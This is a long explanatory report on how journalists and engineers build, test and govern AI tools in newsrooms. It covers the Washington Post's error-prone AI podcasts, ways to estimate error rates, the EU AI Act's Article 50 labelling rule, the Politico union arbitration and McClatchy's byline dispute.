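Later research at the BBC found that most journalists had little influence over AI. From 2020 to 2023, researchers did "action research" there, trying to improve the workplace while studying it. They interviewed more than a dozen BBC journalists and held workshops with journalists, technologists and academics, according to The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom*. Most journalists used ready-made tools and ended up as "observers" of AI in their industry. AI seemed so invisible and abstract that it could discourage them from engaging with it.

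By contrast, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues wrote that the BBC treated journalists as creators of AI tools. Both accounts may be accurate, since a few editors can work closely with data scientists while thousands of other staff have no contact with data scientists at all. A newsroom that cites one successful partnership may therefore overestimate what the rest of its staff know.

The action researchers were not complete outsiders. One of them, Bronwyn Jones, is a former BBC reporter, and in *Making news work*, Jones and Jones call themselves "embedded practitioner-researchers". Their experience probably helped them speak to journalists in familiar terms, but it may also have influenced what they noticed.

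The main difficulty at the Associated Press (AP) was that people expected too much of AI. For *AI Hype and its Function*, Schaetz and Schjøtt spent eight months in 2023 following a programme in which AP and university developers built tools for five small newsrooms. After ChatGPT appeared, attendance at AP's online seminars rose from fewer than 100 to more than 1,500, and the project managers ended up lowering expectations. The newsrooms questioned whether the tools would save time, because a person still had to check the output.

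Two of the AP projects show how knowledge from both sides can improve a tool. KSAT-TV in San Antonio wanted automatic transcripts and summaries of press conferences. The team concluded that no AI transcript was perfect, so it had a person check each transcript before the model summarized it. That person can correct a misheard word, which an editor would find harder to spot in a fluent summary.

At the Brainerd Dispatch in Minnesota, a tool wrote short news stories from police logs. It left out names, race and ethnicity to avoid publicly shaming people who had been arrested but not convicted. An engineer who checked only whether the tool copied the log correctly would have had no reason to omit an accurate name. The developers also learned that police agencies used many formats, and limited the tool to three agencies.

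| Research | Whom it covered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 26 people at five Chinese organisations | Engineers had to guess what journalists wanted |
| Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues | 22 people at the BBC and The Times | Journalists had little time to learn new tools |
| BBC action research | More than a dozen BBC journalists, plus workshops | Most journalists had no say in tools they found abstract |
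| Schaetz and Schjøtt | AP's programme for small newsrooms | People expected more of the tools than they could do |

The differences between these studies may partly reflect whom the researchers asked. Xiao and colleagues interviewed both groups at length, and the engineers were free to complain. The BBC engineers were explaining how they had bridged the gap. Only the AP researchers followed a programme over many months, and they mostly watched online meetings instead of journalists at work.

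### What may be particular to China

The Chinese journalists faced political pressures that their British and American colleagues did not. One said they were responsible to the Communist Party and the state as well as to readers. An error could bring political scrutiny, but newsrooms also had to adopt AI to meet the government's expectations, and they often showed off the results during official inspections.

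A newsroom under pressure both to innovate and to be cautious has a reason to commission an AI tool and a reason not to rely on it. One engineer couldn't tell whether the industry wanted innovation or caution. Journalists may also find it awkward to admit that a tool is useless after their newsroom has presented it to officials as a success. This could explain some of their silence, although the study doesn't test the idea.

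The high rank of editors is less unusual. Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people in Dutch media in 2023 for *On Controlled Change* and found that journalists there also set the terms on which they used AI. Journalists in one newsroom sent the IT department a wish list, which could lead to the same trouble as in China if it listed tasks without explaining what a good result would be. Another newsroom brought its data scientists to the news floor and asked them what was possible while it was still writing its rules.

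Engineers can also be the dominant group. Xiao and colleagues cite research by Lynge Asbjørn Møller in which developers and data scientists took the lead in programs that choose which stories readers see, partly because they had little contact with journalists. Editors' high rank therefore can't be the only cause of the knowledge gap.

Poor communication occurs outside China too. *Lost in translation*, a study of Dutch investigative journalists, found that problems in communicating with IT staff held back their use of AI. *Knowledge Silos as a Barrier to Responsible AI Practices in Journalism* (Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues, 2025) investigated four Dutch organisations for "knowledge silos", where information stays within one part of an organisation.

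Some conflicts would remain even if engineers and journalists understood each other perfectly. A reporter may know exactly how a writing tool works and still object to it, because the disagreement is about who should write the news. In early 2026, according to Tani, one of AP's leaders on AI told staff that resisting AI was "futile".

### Cooperating without the same expertise

Engineers and journalists can work together without mastering each other's jobs. Scholars of science have developed several ideas about how such cooperation works, and Xiao and colleagues apply some of them to newsrooms.

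A trading zone is a setting where groups with different expertise, goals and values find enough common ground to cooperate. The historian Peter Galison developed the idea to explain how different kinds of physicists and engineers worked together. At the BBC, one engineer went to early morning news meetings and presented data on what audiences were reading. The editors could use the data to plan the day's stories without knowing how the software worked, and the engineer didn't need to know how to choose a story. But Xiao and colleagues argue that a trading zone becomes just technical support if engineers can only take orders.

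A boundary object is something that both groups can use for their own purposes. BBC staff used "explainability documents" to discuss what a tool was for and how its model worked. An editor could check a document for the tool's limits, and a data scientist could use the same document to explain a design choice. A misquoted sentence shown next to the original can also be a boundary object, because the editor sees a false quotation and the engineer sees a test case.

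In T3's newsroom, the journalist and the engineer could both use the word "fairness" without noticing how differently they understood it. An actual article that the journalist considered unfair would have given them something specific to disagree about.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do their work. A former journalist at the BBC attended the data scientists' short team meetings to build trust and translate between them and the newsroom. She needed to understand what a model could do and what her colleagues worried about, but she didn't need to build a model herself.

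These ideas help describe cooperation that works and suggest where to look when it fails. However, none of the newsroom studies measured whether such meetings, documents or translators reduced the number of published errors.

### Who should learn what

People who want to close the gap disagree about who should do most of the learning. One option is to teach journalists more about AI. Cifliku and Heuer cite the journalism researcher Eddy Borges-Rey, who thinks teaching journalists data skills and basic programming is more rewarding than teaching programmers to do complex journalism well.

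Journalists' use of AI strengthens this argument. In a Reuters Institute survey, 56% of British journalists used AI professionally at least once a week, and only 16% had never used it for journalism. When a reporter opens ChatGPT, no engineer from the newsroom is there to prevent a mistake. Training bodies have begun to respond. For *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026), the NCTJ, a British training council, interviewed 14 journalists and editors as the first stage of a project to guide the use of AI across its training.

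The main objection is that technical detail burdens journalists without helping them. Xiao and colleagues cite Yang and others, who argue that professionals should understand what a technology can and can't do, and leave the technical side to engineers. All 17 Chinese journalists felt that most AI technology was remote from their daily work, and one asked whether they really needed to understand machine learning to write news. A German reporter said they had neither time nor patience to practise with new technology.

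This objection is convincing against a course on neural networks, but much less so against a short lesson on how a particular tool fails. An editor can check a quotation without knowing how a model calculates probabilities, but does need to know that a chatbot may describe a web page it couldn't open. It also helps to distinguish between kinds of AI, as Bronwyn Jones recommends, because template automation and LLMs need different checks.

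Another option is to teach engineers about journalism. An engineer who learns that words in quotation marks must match the source can write a check that runs on every summary, whereas a trained editor must catch each bad quotation separately. Borges-Rey's doubts about teaching programmers complex journalism seem reasonable for news judgement. A BBC engineer called that judgement "something of a secret sauce" and thought software people could only partly break it down.

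Engineers could prevent many errors without learning to judge what is news. Rules about quoting, attributing statements and naming suspects are much more explicit, and a standards editor could explain the main ones in an afternoon. But a newsroom can teach only its own engineers, and those at a company such as OpenAI, who build products for millions of customers, are unlikely to attend a newsroom's training.

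A third option is to employ people who know both fields. *Plotting a career path at the intersection of AI and journalism* (Weiss, 2021) describes Anna Vissens, who trained as a physicist, worked in insurance and then journalism, and became lead data scientist at the Guardian. A person with this background can recognise a misquotation and identify the records an engineer needs to trace it.

Such people are hard to find, and small newspapers may not be able to pay them. According to research that Cifliku and Heuer cite, AI specialists can become a burden if a newsroom has no practical use that justifies the cost. A single translator can also become a bottleneck. If every question goes through one person, colleagues have less reason to learn, and much of the knowledge disappears when that person leaves.

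Participants in the Chinese workshops thought lessons alone would not be enough and wanted journalists and engineers to build things together, with shared glossaries and early prototypes. That is feasible only where the two work for the same organisation or meet regularly. A large newsroom that builds its own tools can do this, and can also teach its engineers the editorial rules and employ a few people with experience of both fields. A local paper that uses ChatGPT can realistically teach only its journalists, and the most useful thing to teach them is how the tool tends to go wrong.

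## Testing a tool before release and reporting its errors afterwards

Before anyone can test a tool against an editorial standard, a journalist and an engineer have to turn the standard into a pass rule, an instruction precise enough that two people applying it to the same text will nearly always reach the same verdict. For example, an engineer who knows that quotations must be exact still has to decide whether a changed comma counts as an error.

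### From a standard to a pass rule

Suppose a newsroom is testing a tool that turns its articles into podcast scripts. It wants to enforce two standards: quotes must be exact, and the tool must not present a source's opinion as the paper's. The pass rules might be:

1. Every passage in quotation marks appears word for word in the article, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and the script attributes it to the same speaker.
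2. Whenever the script repeats a judgement that the article attributes to someone, it attributes the judgement to that person in the same sentence.

One article quotes a housing campaigner, Grace Okafor, who calls the mayor's building plan "a gift to developers". The table compares an editor's verdicts with the results of a simple program that searches the article for each quoted passage.

| Line in the script | Program | Editor |
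|---|---|---|
| Okafor called the plan "a gift to developers" | Pass | Pass |
| Okafor called the plan "a giveaway to developers" | Fail | Fail: altered quotation |
| The mayor called the plan "a gift to developers" | Pass | Fail: wrong speaker |
| The plan is a gift to developers | Pass | Fail: Okafor's opinion as the paper's |
| Developers are about to get everything they wanted | Pass | Fail: the same opinion in new words |

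The program finds one of the four faults. An engineer could extend it to flag Okafor's words when they appear without quotation marks, which would catch the fourth line. Comparing speakers' names would catch the third, but not reliably, because scripts often use "she" or "the campaigner" instead of a name. The last line shares almost no words with the quotation, so someone has to understand that it expresses Okafor's opinion. A second LLM could look for such lines, but the newsroom would first have to compare its results with editors' judgments.

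Listeners can't hear quotation marks, so an editor may want to apply the first rule to any words that sound like a direct quotation.

A script can also favour one side without breaking either rule. For Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, reporters listened to podcasts that Google's NotebookLM had made from their own stories. Gabriela Flores, a freelancer at The Wave in New York, had written about the mayor's approach to two infrastructure projects. She found that the podcast concentrated on one project and more or less took the protesters' perspective. A script could do that while attributing every opinion correctly, by giving the protesters most of the time. The opinion rule therefore also needs an editor who knows the article to check whether the whole script favours a side that the article didn't.

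Someone has to listen to the finished audio as well as check the script, because some problems, such as a mispronounced name, appear only in the audio. Parsa Hejabi, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Straight Arrow that the voice, music and pacing can add an emotional framing that the source doesn't have.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers apply both rules to 300 scripts and find no errors. If the tool made an error in 1% of scripts, the chance of this result would be

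0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The newsroom can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a clean test is 3 divided by the number of outputs tested.

| Scripts tested, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

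An error rate of 1% per story can still affect most regular listeners. With four stories per episode, about 4% of episodes would include at least one error. Someone who listened daily for a month would hear 120 stories and have a 70% chance of hearing at least one error.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every error. If they catch only 70%, a clean test of 300 scripts is compatible with a true error rate of 1.4%. A newsroom that tested the tool on 300 sports and weather stories has also learned little about how it handles reports on a murder trial.

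### Setting the threshold before the test

A newsroom also has to decide how well a tool must perform in tests before release. It should set this threshold before anyone sees the results, because a team that has worked on a tool for months will be tempted to choose a threshold that the tool has already met. Editors who dislike the tool can also raise the threshold after the tool passes.

The threshold should set separate limits for serious and minor faults. For the podcast tool, it might allow up to 15 clumsy sentences in 300 scripts, but no false quotations or misplaced opinions. With a single combined limit, a tool that invented a quotation could still pass if the rest of its writing was smooth. The newsroom should also name the person who can override the threshold and require that person to write down the reason.

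A strict threshold will reject some fairly good tools. A tool that makes a serious error in 0.5% of scripts has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 scripts without one, and a tool that makes a serious error in 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the newsroom considers 0.5% acceptable, it needs a larger test that allows a few serious errors.

A team that repeats the test until the tool passes will eventually get a lucky result. The tool with the 0.5% rate has a 53% chance of passing at least once in three rounds, even if nobody improves it. The team should repeat a test only after changing something that could have caused the failures, and use new articles each time.

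### The Washington Post's podcasts

On 10 December 2025, The Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* describes a podcast in which two synthetic hosts discussed roughly four stories chosen from the user's reading and listening history. Users could also pick the topics, the hosts and a length of four to eight minutes. In *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025), Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, said that one LLM turned a Post story into a short script, a second vetted the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice read the result. Kattleman did not describe any step at which a person approved the script.

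The Post had tested the tool in two ways. The product team built an algorithm that scored factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was. People also rated scripts in three rounds of tests, marking each script a pass if the newsroom could publish it and a fail if not. Tani (2025) obtained a summary of the results and reports in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

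The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompt probably wouldn't help much and could add risk. The product review team still recommended release. It planned to keep working with the newsroom on the remaining problems and to label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors.

Within 48 hours of the release of the Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts, staff had found many errors. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that these ranged from mispronounced words to misattributed and invented quotations. Some episodes presented a source's view as the paper's position. *The Post's A.I. 'Disaster'* (Darcy, 2025) reports that dozens of staff joined a discussion in the newsroom's standards channel on Slack, where one asked what guardrails there were to ensure accuracy. Karen Pensiero, the Post's head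 of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us".

Testers failed 68% to 84% of the scripts, but they had instructions to fail any script they had doubts about, because the aim was to collect as full a list of problems as possible. A failed script therefore did not necessarily contain a false statement, and the failure rates are a poor estimate of how often serious faults occur. Even if half of the failures were only precautions, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would still have been unpublishable.

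The meaning of the failure rate also depends on what the testers counted as a script. If each script was a whole episode of four stories, and the stories failed independently, a failure rate of 68% to 84% for episodes would mean about 25% to 37% for single stories. Tani doesn't give the number of scripts, the order of the three results or the share of failures that involved quotations. A breakdown of failures by rule would have been more useful than the overall rate for deciding on release, because clumsy phrasing may be tolerable in an experiment but an invented quotation isn't.

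Some of the product team saw the errors as a normal part of testing a new feature. A spokesperson told Tani that digital products go through research, design and development before real users try a beta version, and that the Post fully launches only those that succeed with customers. In Morrissey's *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*, recorded shortly before the release, the Post's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, described a more general difference in attitude and could see both sides. He said technology people are used to experiments and can live with getting something slightly wrong, whereas news people learned to aim for perfection because print is permanent.

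The Post also had a commercial reason. It wanted younger listeners, and a product executive at a rival news organisation told Tani, who published the leaked results, that personalisation is one of the features users request most. Tani called the Post's habit of trying several products forward-thinking.

One editor was astonished that the Post had released the podcast tool and accused the paper of deliberately warping its own journalism. The editor pointed out that the White House had just put up a website attacking journalists, including for stories with corrections, and wrote, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately." Some in the newsroom thought a human journalist would lose their job over such mistakes. The Post staff union objected that the paper corrects errors in its stories but was holding the podcast to a lower standard.

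The two groups disagreed mainly about whether a false quotation is like a software bug. A beta release works well when users can see what has gone wrong, such as an app crashing, and developers can fix it in the next version. But a listener who hears an invented quotation has no reason to doubt it, and the person misquoted may never find out.

In its app, the Post advised listeners to "verify information" by comparing the podcast with its sources. But the podcast was partly for people on the move, who can't easily stop to read four articles. Checking was easier with the Post's earlier chatbot, Climate Answers, which previewed the paragraphs around the information it had used (Nieman Lab, 2024).

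The Post's measures of success wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Kattleman told Digiday that the team would look at how often listeners returned and how much they engaged with the podcast, but someone who enjoys an episode with a false quotation will probably still come back for the next one.

The internal review also weakened the product team's argument, because it suggested that the remaining faults would not be easy to fix. A staff-only trial would have been a reasonable compromise, since reporters know what their own stories say and found serious errors within two days of the public release. Tani does not mention the Post agreeing in advance on a failure rate at which it would hold the tool back.

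The Post kept the podcast. In May 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* described the Post as still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts. Digiday's *AI podcast experiments march on with Forbes’ new daily audio briefing* reported that the podcast was still running in the app in mid-June. Neither account gives a later failure rate, so it is unclear whether the scripts have improved.

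Forbes, which launched an AI audio briefing on 29 May 2026, told Digiday that it had learned from the Post's experience. A person checks each episode before release. This is easy for Forbes because it makes one five-minute episode a day for everyone, while the Post makes different episodes for different listeners. The Post could still have people check the script for each story once and let the software choose which approved scripts each listener hears. If it adapted 150 stories a day and an editor spent three minutes on each, the checks would take seven and a half hours. They would take longer if every story needed a separate script for each pair of hosts.

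### What a useful error report contains

Staff who complain in a Slack channel can raise the alarm quickly, but an engineer needs more than a message that the podcast invented a quotation. The Post's podcast changed during the day and differed between users, so a colleague who opened the app an hour later might have heard something else. A report on such a tool could look like this:

| Field | Example |
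|---|---|
| Input | The article as it stood at 7:10, the full prompt, and the listener's choice of hosts and length |
| Output | The script and the audio file, with the faulty sentence marked |
| Time | Tuesday, 7:42 |
| Version | The dated names of both models, and version 14 of the prompt |
| Rule broken | Rule 2: a source's opinion presented as the paper's |

An engineer can replay the pipeline with the first four items. Software should record those items automatically, because an editor on deadline won't copy out a prompt. The editor then only has to mark the sentence and choose a rule.

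Recording which editorial rule a sentence breaks tells the engineer why the sentence is wrong. "The plan is a gift to developers" looks like an accurate summary of the article to someone who doesn't know that the newspaper can't say it in its own voice. The record also lets the newsroom count how often the tool breaks each rule. If no existing rule covers an error, the newsroom may need a new one.

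A journalist and an engineer should sort the reports together. They deal first with anything that could harm someone, such as a false accusation, and correct it publicly before looking for the cause. Then they separate the tool's errors from mistakes it repeated from the article, which go to the desk that published it, and from complaints about taste, such as a host's forced laugh.

Next, they group the remaining reports. Ten complaints about the same sentence count as one error, but ten scripts that each present a source's view as the paper's suggest a fault in something they share, such as the prompt. Every confirmed error should then go into the evaluation set, so that the engineers can check whether the next version repeats it. They also need to test that version on new articles, because it can avoid all the old errors and still make new ones.

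The number of error reports can fall even when the error rate does not. If staff send 20 reports in the first week and 5 in the fourth, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its output or given up on reporting. Regular checks of a random sample of the output can show whether the tool has improved. Telling staff what happened to their reports also helps, since few will keep sending them if nobody replies.

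### When to switch a tool off

The newsroom should decide before release what would make it switch the tool off, for the same reason it sets the release threshold early. For the worst errors, one case should be enough to do so. If a podcast tool publishes an invented quotation, the newsroom can't know how many other episodes contain one until it checks them.

For less serious errors, the newsroom needs a weekly limit for switching the tool off that is unlikely to be reached by chance when the error rate is acceptable. If the newsroom accepts one minor factual error per 1,000 outputs and the tool produces 500 outputs a day, it should expect 3.5 errors a week. Five or more would occur by chance in about 27% of weeks, so a limit of five would cause frequent false alarms. Nine or more would occur in only about 1% of weeks, which makes nine a sensible limit. If staff notice only half of the errors,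 they will report fewer, so the limit should be lower.

A newsroom can respond to errors without withdrawing the whole product. Engineers can return to the previous version if the errors began with an update. They can also drop any story whose script fails the quotation check, or have the synthetic voice read the original article, which removes the step that rewrites the text. An editor on the night shift needs the authority and a working button to do this, because a committee that meets monthly can't respond in time if a false accusation goes out overnight.

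### The Sacramento Bee's missing correction

McClatchy journalists were assured that the company's rewriting tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR. When someone noticed the faulty sentence in the Sacramento Bee's AI version of its Swalwell story, the newspaper removed the sentence but published no correction, apparently in breach of McClatchy's policy.

The deletion stopped new readers from seeing the error, but earlier readers got no notice that part of the article was wrong. The deletion also made the cause of the error harder to establish, because CJR and McClatchy disagree about whether the sentence conflated different women's experiences or was merely unclear about who had made a statement.

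These explanations call for different fixes. If the tool merged two witnesses' accounts, engineers should test whether it keeps anonymous sources apart. If the sentence was only ambiguous, an instruction to repeat each witness's label might be enough. Someone with the original sentence and the reporters' notes could tell in a few minutes which explanation is right, but a reader of the current article can't.

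A newsroom can delete a line from its website and still record the error internally. CJR doesn't report whether McClatchy kept such a record. Without one, silent fixes also lead the newsroom to underestimate how often its tool makes errors. If editors record only 5 of 20 errors and quietly fix the rest, the measured error rate is a quarter of the true one. Managers may then release the tool more widely or reduce the checks.

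When The New York Times corrected a quotation attributed to Poilievre, it explained that an AI tool had presented a summary as a quotation. With that explanation, engineers at any newsroom could write a test for the same fault.

### Ways to bring engineers and journalists together

Engineers and journalists need to work together on both the rules a tool must meet to pass testing and the reports of its errors, and newsrooms arrange this in several ways. None of the accounts of these practices includes a measurement of whether errors fell. The Post's failure rates are the most specific test results here, but they cover only one tool and became public only through a leak.

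In workshops held by Xiao and colleagues, Chinese journalists and engineers proposed shared glossaries. One journalist thought that much of the initial confusion would disappear if both sides agreed on what "fairness" and "engagement" meant. A definition alone may not be enough, because it could define "fair" as "balanced", which is just as vague. An entry would be more useful if it also included a rule for deciding whether a line passes and a few examples of lines that pass and fail.

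Some participants hoped for software that would turn a word such as "fairness" into measures and design options. One journalist thought this could save months of trial and error. But like the engineer who was told to "just make sure it's fair", the software could only list possible meanings, and the journalist would still have to choose one.

The participants also wanted engineers to build rough early versions of tools for journalists to try, so that both groups could drop bad ideas before putting much work into them. An engineer said that journalists can explain what they need better with a rough prototype or even a flow chart than in an abstract discussion. This is plausible, and with a prototype, engineers might have learned early on that a journalist didn't want a count of positive and negative comments.

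Prototypes are much worse at revealing rare errors, which a journalist who tries a tool ten times will probably not see. At the Post, Kattleman said that reaching the demonstration stage hadn't been difficult and that refining the podcast was harder. A newsroom can use a prototype to decide what to build, but it needs a proper test to decide whether to release the tool. The researchers didn't follow any newsroom that adopted either proposal.

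The BBC's responsible AI team puts people who can measure errors close to those who write the rules. The people measuring errors can also look for patterns that no single error report would reveal. In the Reuters Institute article, the team's leader, James Fletcher, describes the purpose of this work but gives no error rates from before or after the team began it. The arrangement is expensive, and a local newspaper probably could not copy it.

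Factchequeado's staff test its chatbot for migrants every fortnight. The chatbot answers from a limited collection of official sources and the organisation's own journalism, so testers can more easily know the right answers. Regular testing is the most direct way to notice when a supplier's change has made a tool worse. The Reuters Institute article doesn't report how many questions the staff ask or how many answers fail.

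The more questions such a test includes, the more likely it is to find infrequent errors. With 50 questions, staff would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one error if the chatbot got 5% of answers wrong, but only about a 40% chance if it got 1% wrong. Testing every two weeks also leaves time for errors to reach users. If a fault began the day after a test and made 5% of answers wrong, a chatbot that gave 200 answers a day would give about 130 wrong ones in the 13 days before the next test. Automated tests can run every day and shorten that delay, but they are better at checking a date or a form number than at judging whether advice is misleading.

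The American newspaper group Hearst has an AI tool, Producer-P, that suggests headlines for search engines and drafts social media posts. Hearst first built it in Slack instead of in the system that journalists publish from. Tim O'Rourke, who leads the group's AI strategy, told Storybench in *From Slack Bots to Story Tools* that the company wanted "a bit of friction", so that journalists would consciously review the text and paste it into the publishing system themselves.

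Requiring people to copy and paste a tool's output guarantees that a person handles every text before publication, but they can copy a headline without comparing it with the story. Pasting can also disconnect the published text from the tool's record of how it was produced, which makes a later error report harder to complete. Keeping a reference number with the text would solve that.

O'Rourke said Hearst planned to connect its tools more closely to the publishing system as staff became more comfortable with AI, but would keep the review compulsory. Comfort is a poor reason to connect them more closely, because reviewers who trust a tool more may check it less. Hearst could test the effect by keeping the Slack version in some newsrooms and moving others to the connected one. Editors who don't know which version was used for each headline could then count the errors in a random sample from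 each group.

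## Who answers for a reviewed text

An editor who approves an AI summary takes on some responsibility for it. How much depends on the law, any union contract and the newsroom's own rules. Those rules usually specify who must review a text, but not what the reviewer has to do. NRK's instruction to check summaries line by line was unusually specific.

### Article 50 and its exception

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, exempts text only if it has both gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or company.

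The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the AI Act by then, but the only change to Article 50 concerned codes of practice. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a grace period runs until 2 December 2026, but it covers only the machine-readable marks that AI companies must add to the output of systems already on the market. Publishers got no extra time, although they don't have to label text generated before August.

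The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Fact-checking is the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content don't count, and neither does merely having an editorial policy. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority.

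The guidelines include examples that resemble common newsroom uses:

| Text | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| An AI summary of a newspaper article, under the editor-in-chief's control and the publisher's responsibility | No |
| An AI translation of an article, reviewed by a person | No |
| AI articles that another AI system edits and a person checks only for grammar | Yes |
| An approved article that an AI tool then substantially rewords | Yes, presumably until someone reviews the new version |
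| A chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No, because the public can't read it |

A newsroom that lets a tool shorten finished articles therefore can't rely on the editing of the original. Someone has to review the short version too, or the newsroom has to label it.

The guidelines' definition doesn't set a minimum time for a review or say what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Article 50 is about telling readers where a text came from, so a newsroom that checks a summary properly and still publishes a false quotation hasn't broken it. People harmed by the error have to rely on other laws, such as defamation. Publishing a summary with neither a review nor a label breaks Article 50 even if the summary is accurate, and the newsroom could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

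The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in its final form on 10 June 2026, offers publishers one way to demonstrate compliance, though by its own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Media companies may apply their existing procedures and professional standards. The European Commission lists 192 signatories to the section that covers publishers, including the Lithuanian news sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas. Publishers that don't sign may get more requests for information from regulators.

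Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television took part in the working groups behind the code, but she is sceptical about how the exception will work in practice. She told the Reuters Institute she worries that people who don't open the source excerpts can easily go one step further and end up with an almost finished piece. An editor might then approve a text whose sources nobody has read, making the review a formality.

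The guidelines rule out that kind of approval, but a regulator can't detect it from the published text, which looks the same however long the editor spent reviewing it. Newsrooms are also free to rely on their existing procedures, so one with weak checks may see no reason to change them.

The duty to label falls on the publisher. Employed journalists don't count as "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. The publisher also remains responsible when freelancers operate a system on its behalf. It is less clear who is responsible when an outside columnist uses AI without telling the editors. The columnist might be the deployer, because the newspaper didn't decide to use the tool.

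Claiming the exception also has legal consequences. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* explains that whoever exercises editorial control takes on editorial, and therefore legal, responsibility for the text. A publisher that leaves off the label because an editor approved the text will find it hard to argue later that only the tool was at fault.

### The Politico arbitration

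In the United States, journalists at Politico enforced human oversight of AI through a union contract. Their union, the PEN Guild, which also represents journalists at sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

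The dispute concerned two products. During the 2024 Democratic convention and that year's vice-presidential debate, Politico posted AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage. Nobody edited them, and they bypassed the system Politico normally used to publish stories. They contained factual errors and broke house style. According to Talking Biz News, the union alleged before the hearing that one summary used the barred phrase "criminal migrants" and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union also complained that Politico had removed these errors quietly instead of following its usual correction procedure.

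The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, generated 500-word reports for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's service for policy professionals. The reports had headlines and cited articles by named Politico journalists, so they looked like the newsroom's work, but no editor reviewed them. The arbitrator found "glaring errors" and misinterpretations in them.

Politico argued that the summaries weren't newsgathering, according to TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025). AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Politico also described the products as experimental and outside traditional news workflows. Both accounts are secondhand, but Politico had a clear reason to argue this, since the oversight clause covered only AI used in newsgathering.

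The argument is more plausible for Report-Builder, which reused published articles, than for Live Summaries, which summarized what politicians had just said. But accepting it would have let Politico avoid the clause by not having its editors review AI text, and oversight matters most when text is unedited.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the union, he found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain, and had released both products without human oversight. The union also reports that he accepted that AI wins if speed is the only goal, but wrote that where accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

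Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also argued that AI products were rapidly changing how people find information and that Politico had to adapt quickly. Their full statement is in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025).

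NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that Politico agreed in 2026, after months of negotiation, to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries. The union had filed its first grievances in August 2024. These must have been about the convention, because the debate took place that October and TokenRing dates Report-Builder to March 2025. The union waited about 15 months for a ruling and longer for a remedy, so the process was slow to protect people who read the reports in the meantime.

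The case also didn't settle how much review is enough. Nobody had checked the output of either product, so the arbitrator didn't have to decide whether a quick look by an editor would have satisfied the contract. His ruling binds only Politico and its union, although other unions will probably cite it.

Under Article 50, unreviewed Live Summaries would now need a label in the EU, but a Report-Builder report might not if only the subscriber who requested it could see it.

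### Reporters' names on rewritten stories

Unions at the newspaper chain McClatchy object mainly to putting reporters' names on stories that the company's AI tool has rewritten. The tool, the "content scaling agent", runs on Anthropic's model Claude. According to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026), more than 30 of the 40 journalists at the Bee have protested by withholding their bylines from the rewritten versions.

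Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, said in TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*, "We don't want the public to think we have anything to do with it." The journalists sent their letter to management on 27 March 2026. On 1 April, the Bee's executive editor assured union leaders that reporters' bylines would not go on AI-generated stories, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Newspapers word their credits for AI-assisted stories differently. Gizmodo's *Newspaper Company Allegedly Puts Humans' Bylines on AI Articles* reports that the Bee names the editor and adds that AI assisted with the story. The Miami Herald describes its versions as "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter. Both papers have unions. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, reportedly told a staff meeting that if reporters had no contractual right to remove their bylines,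 "we're going to use their name".

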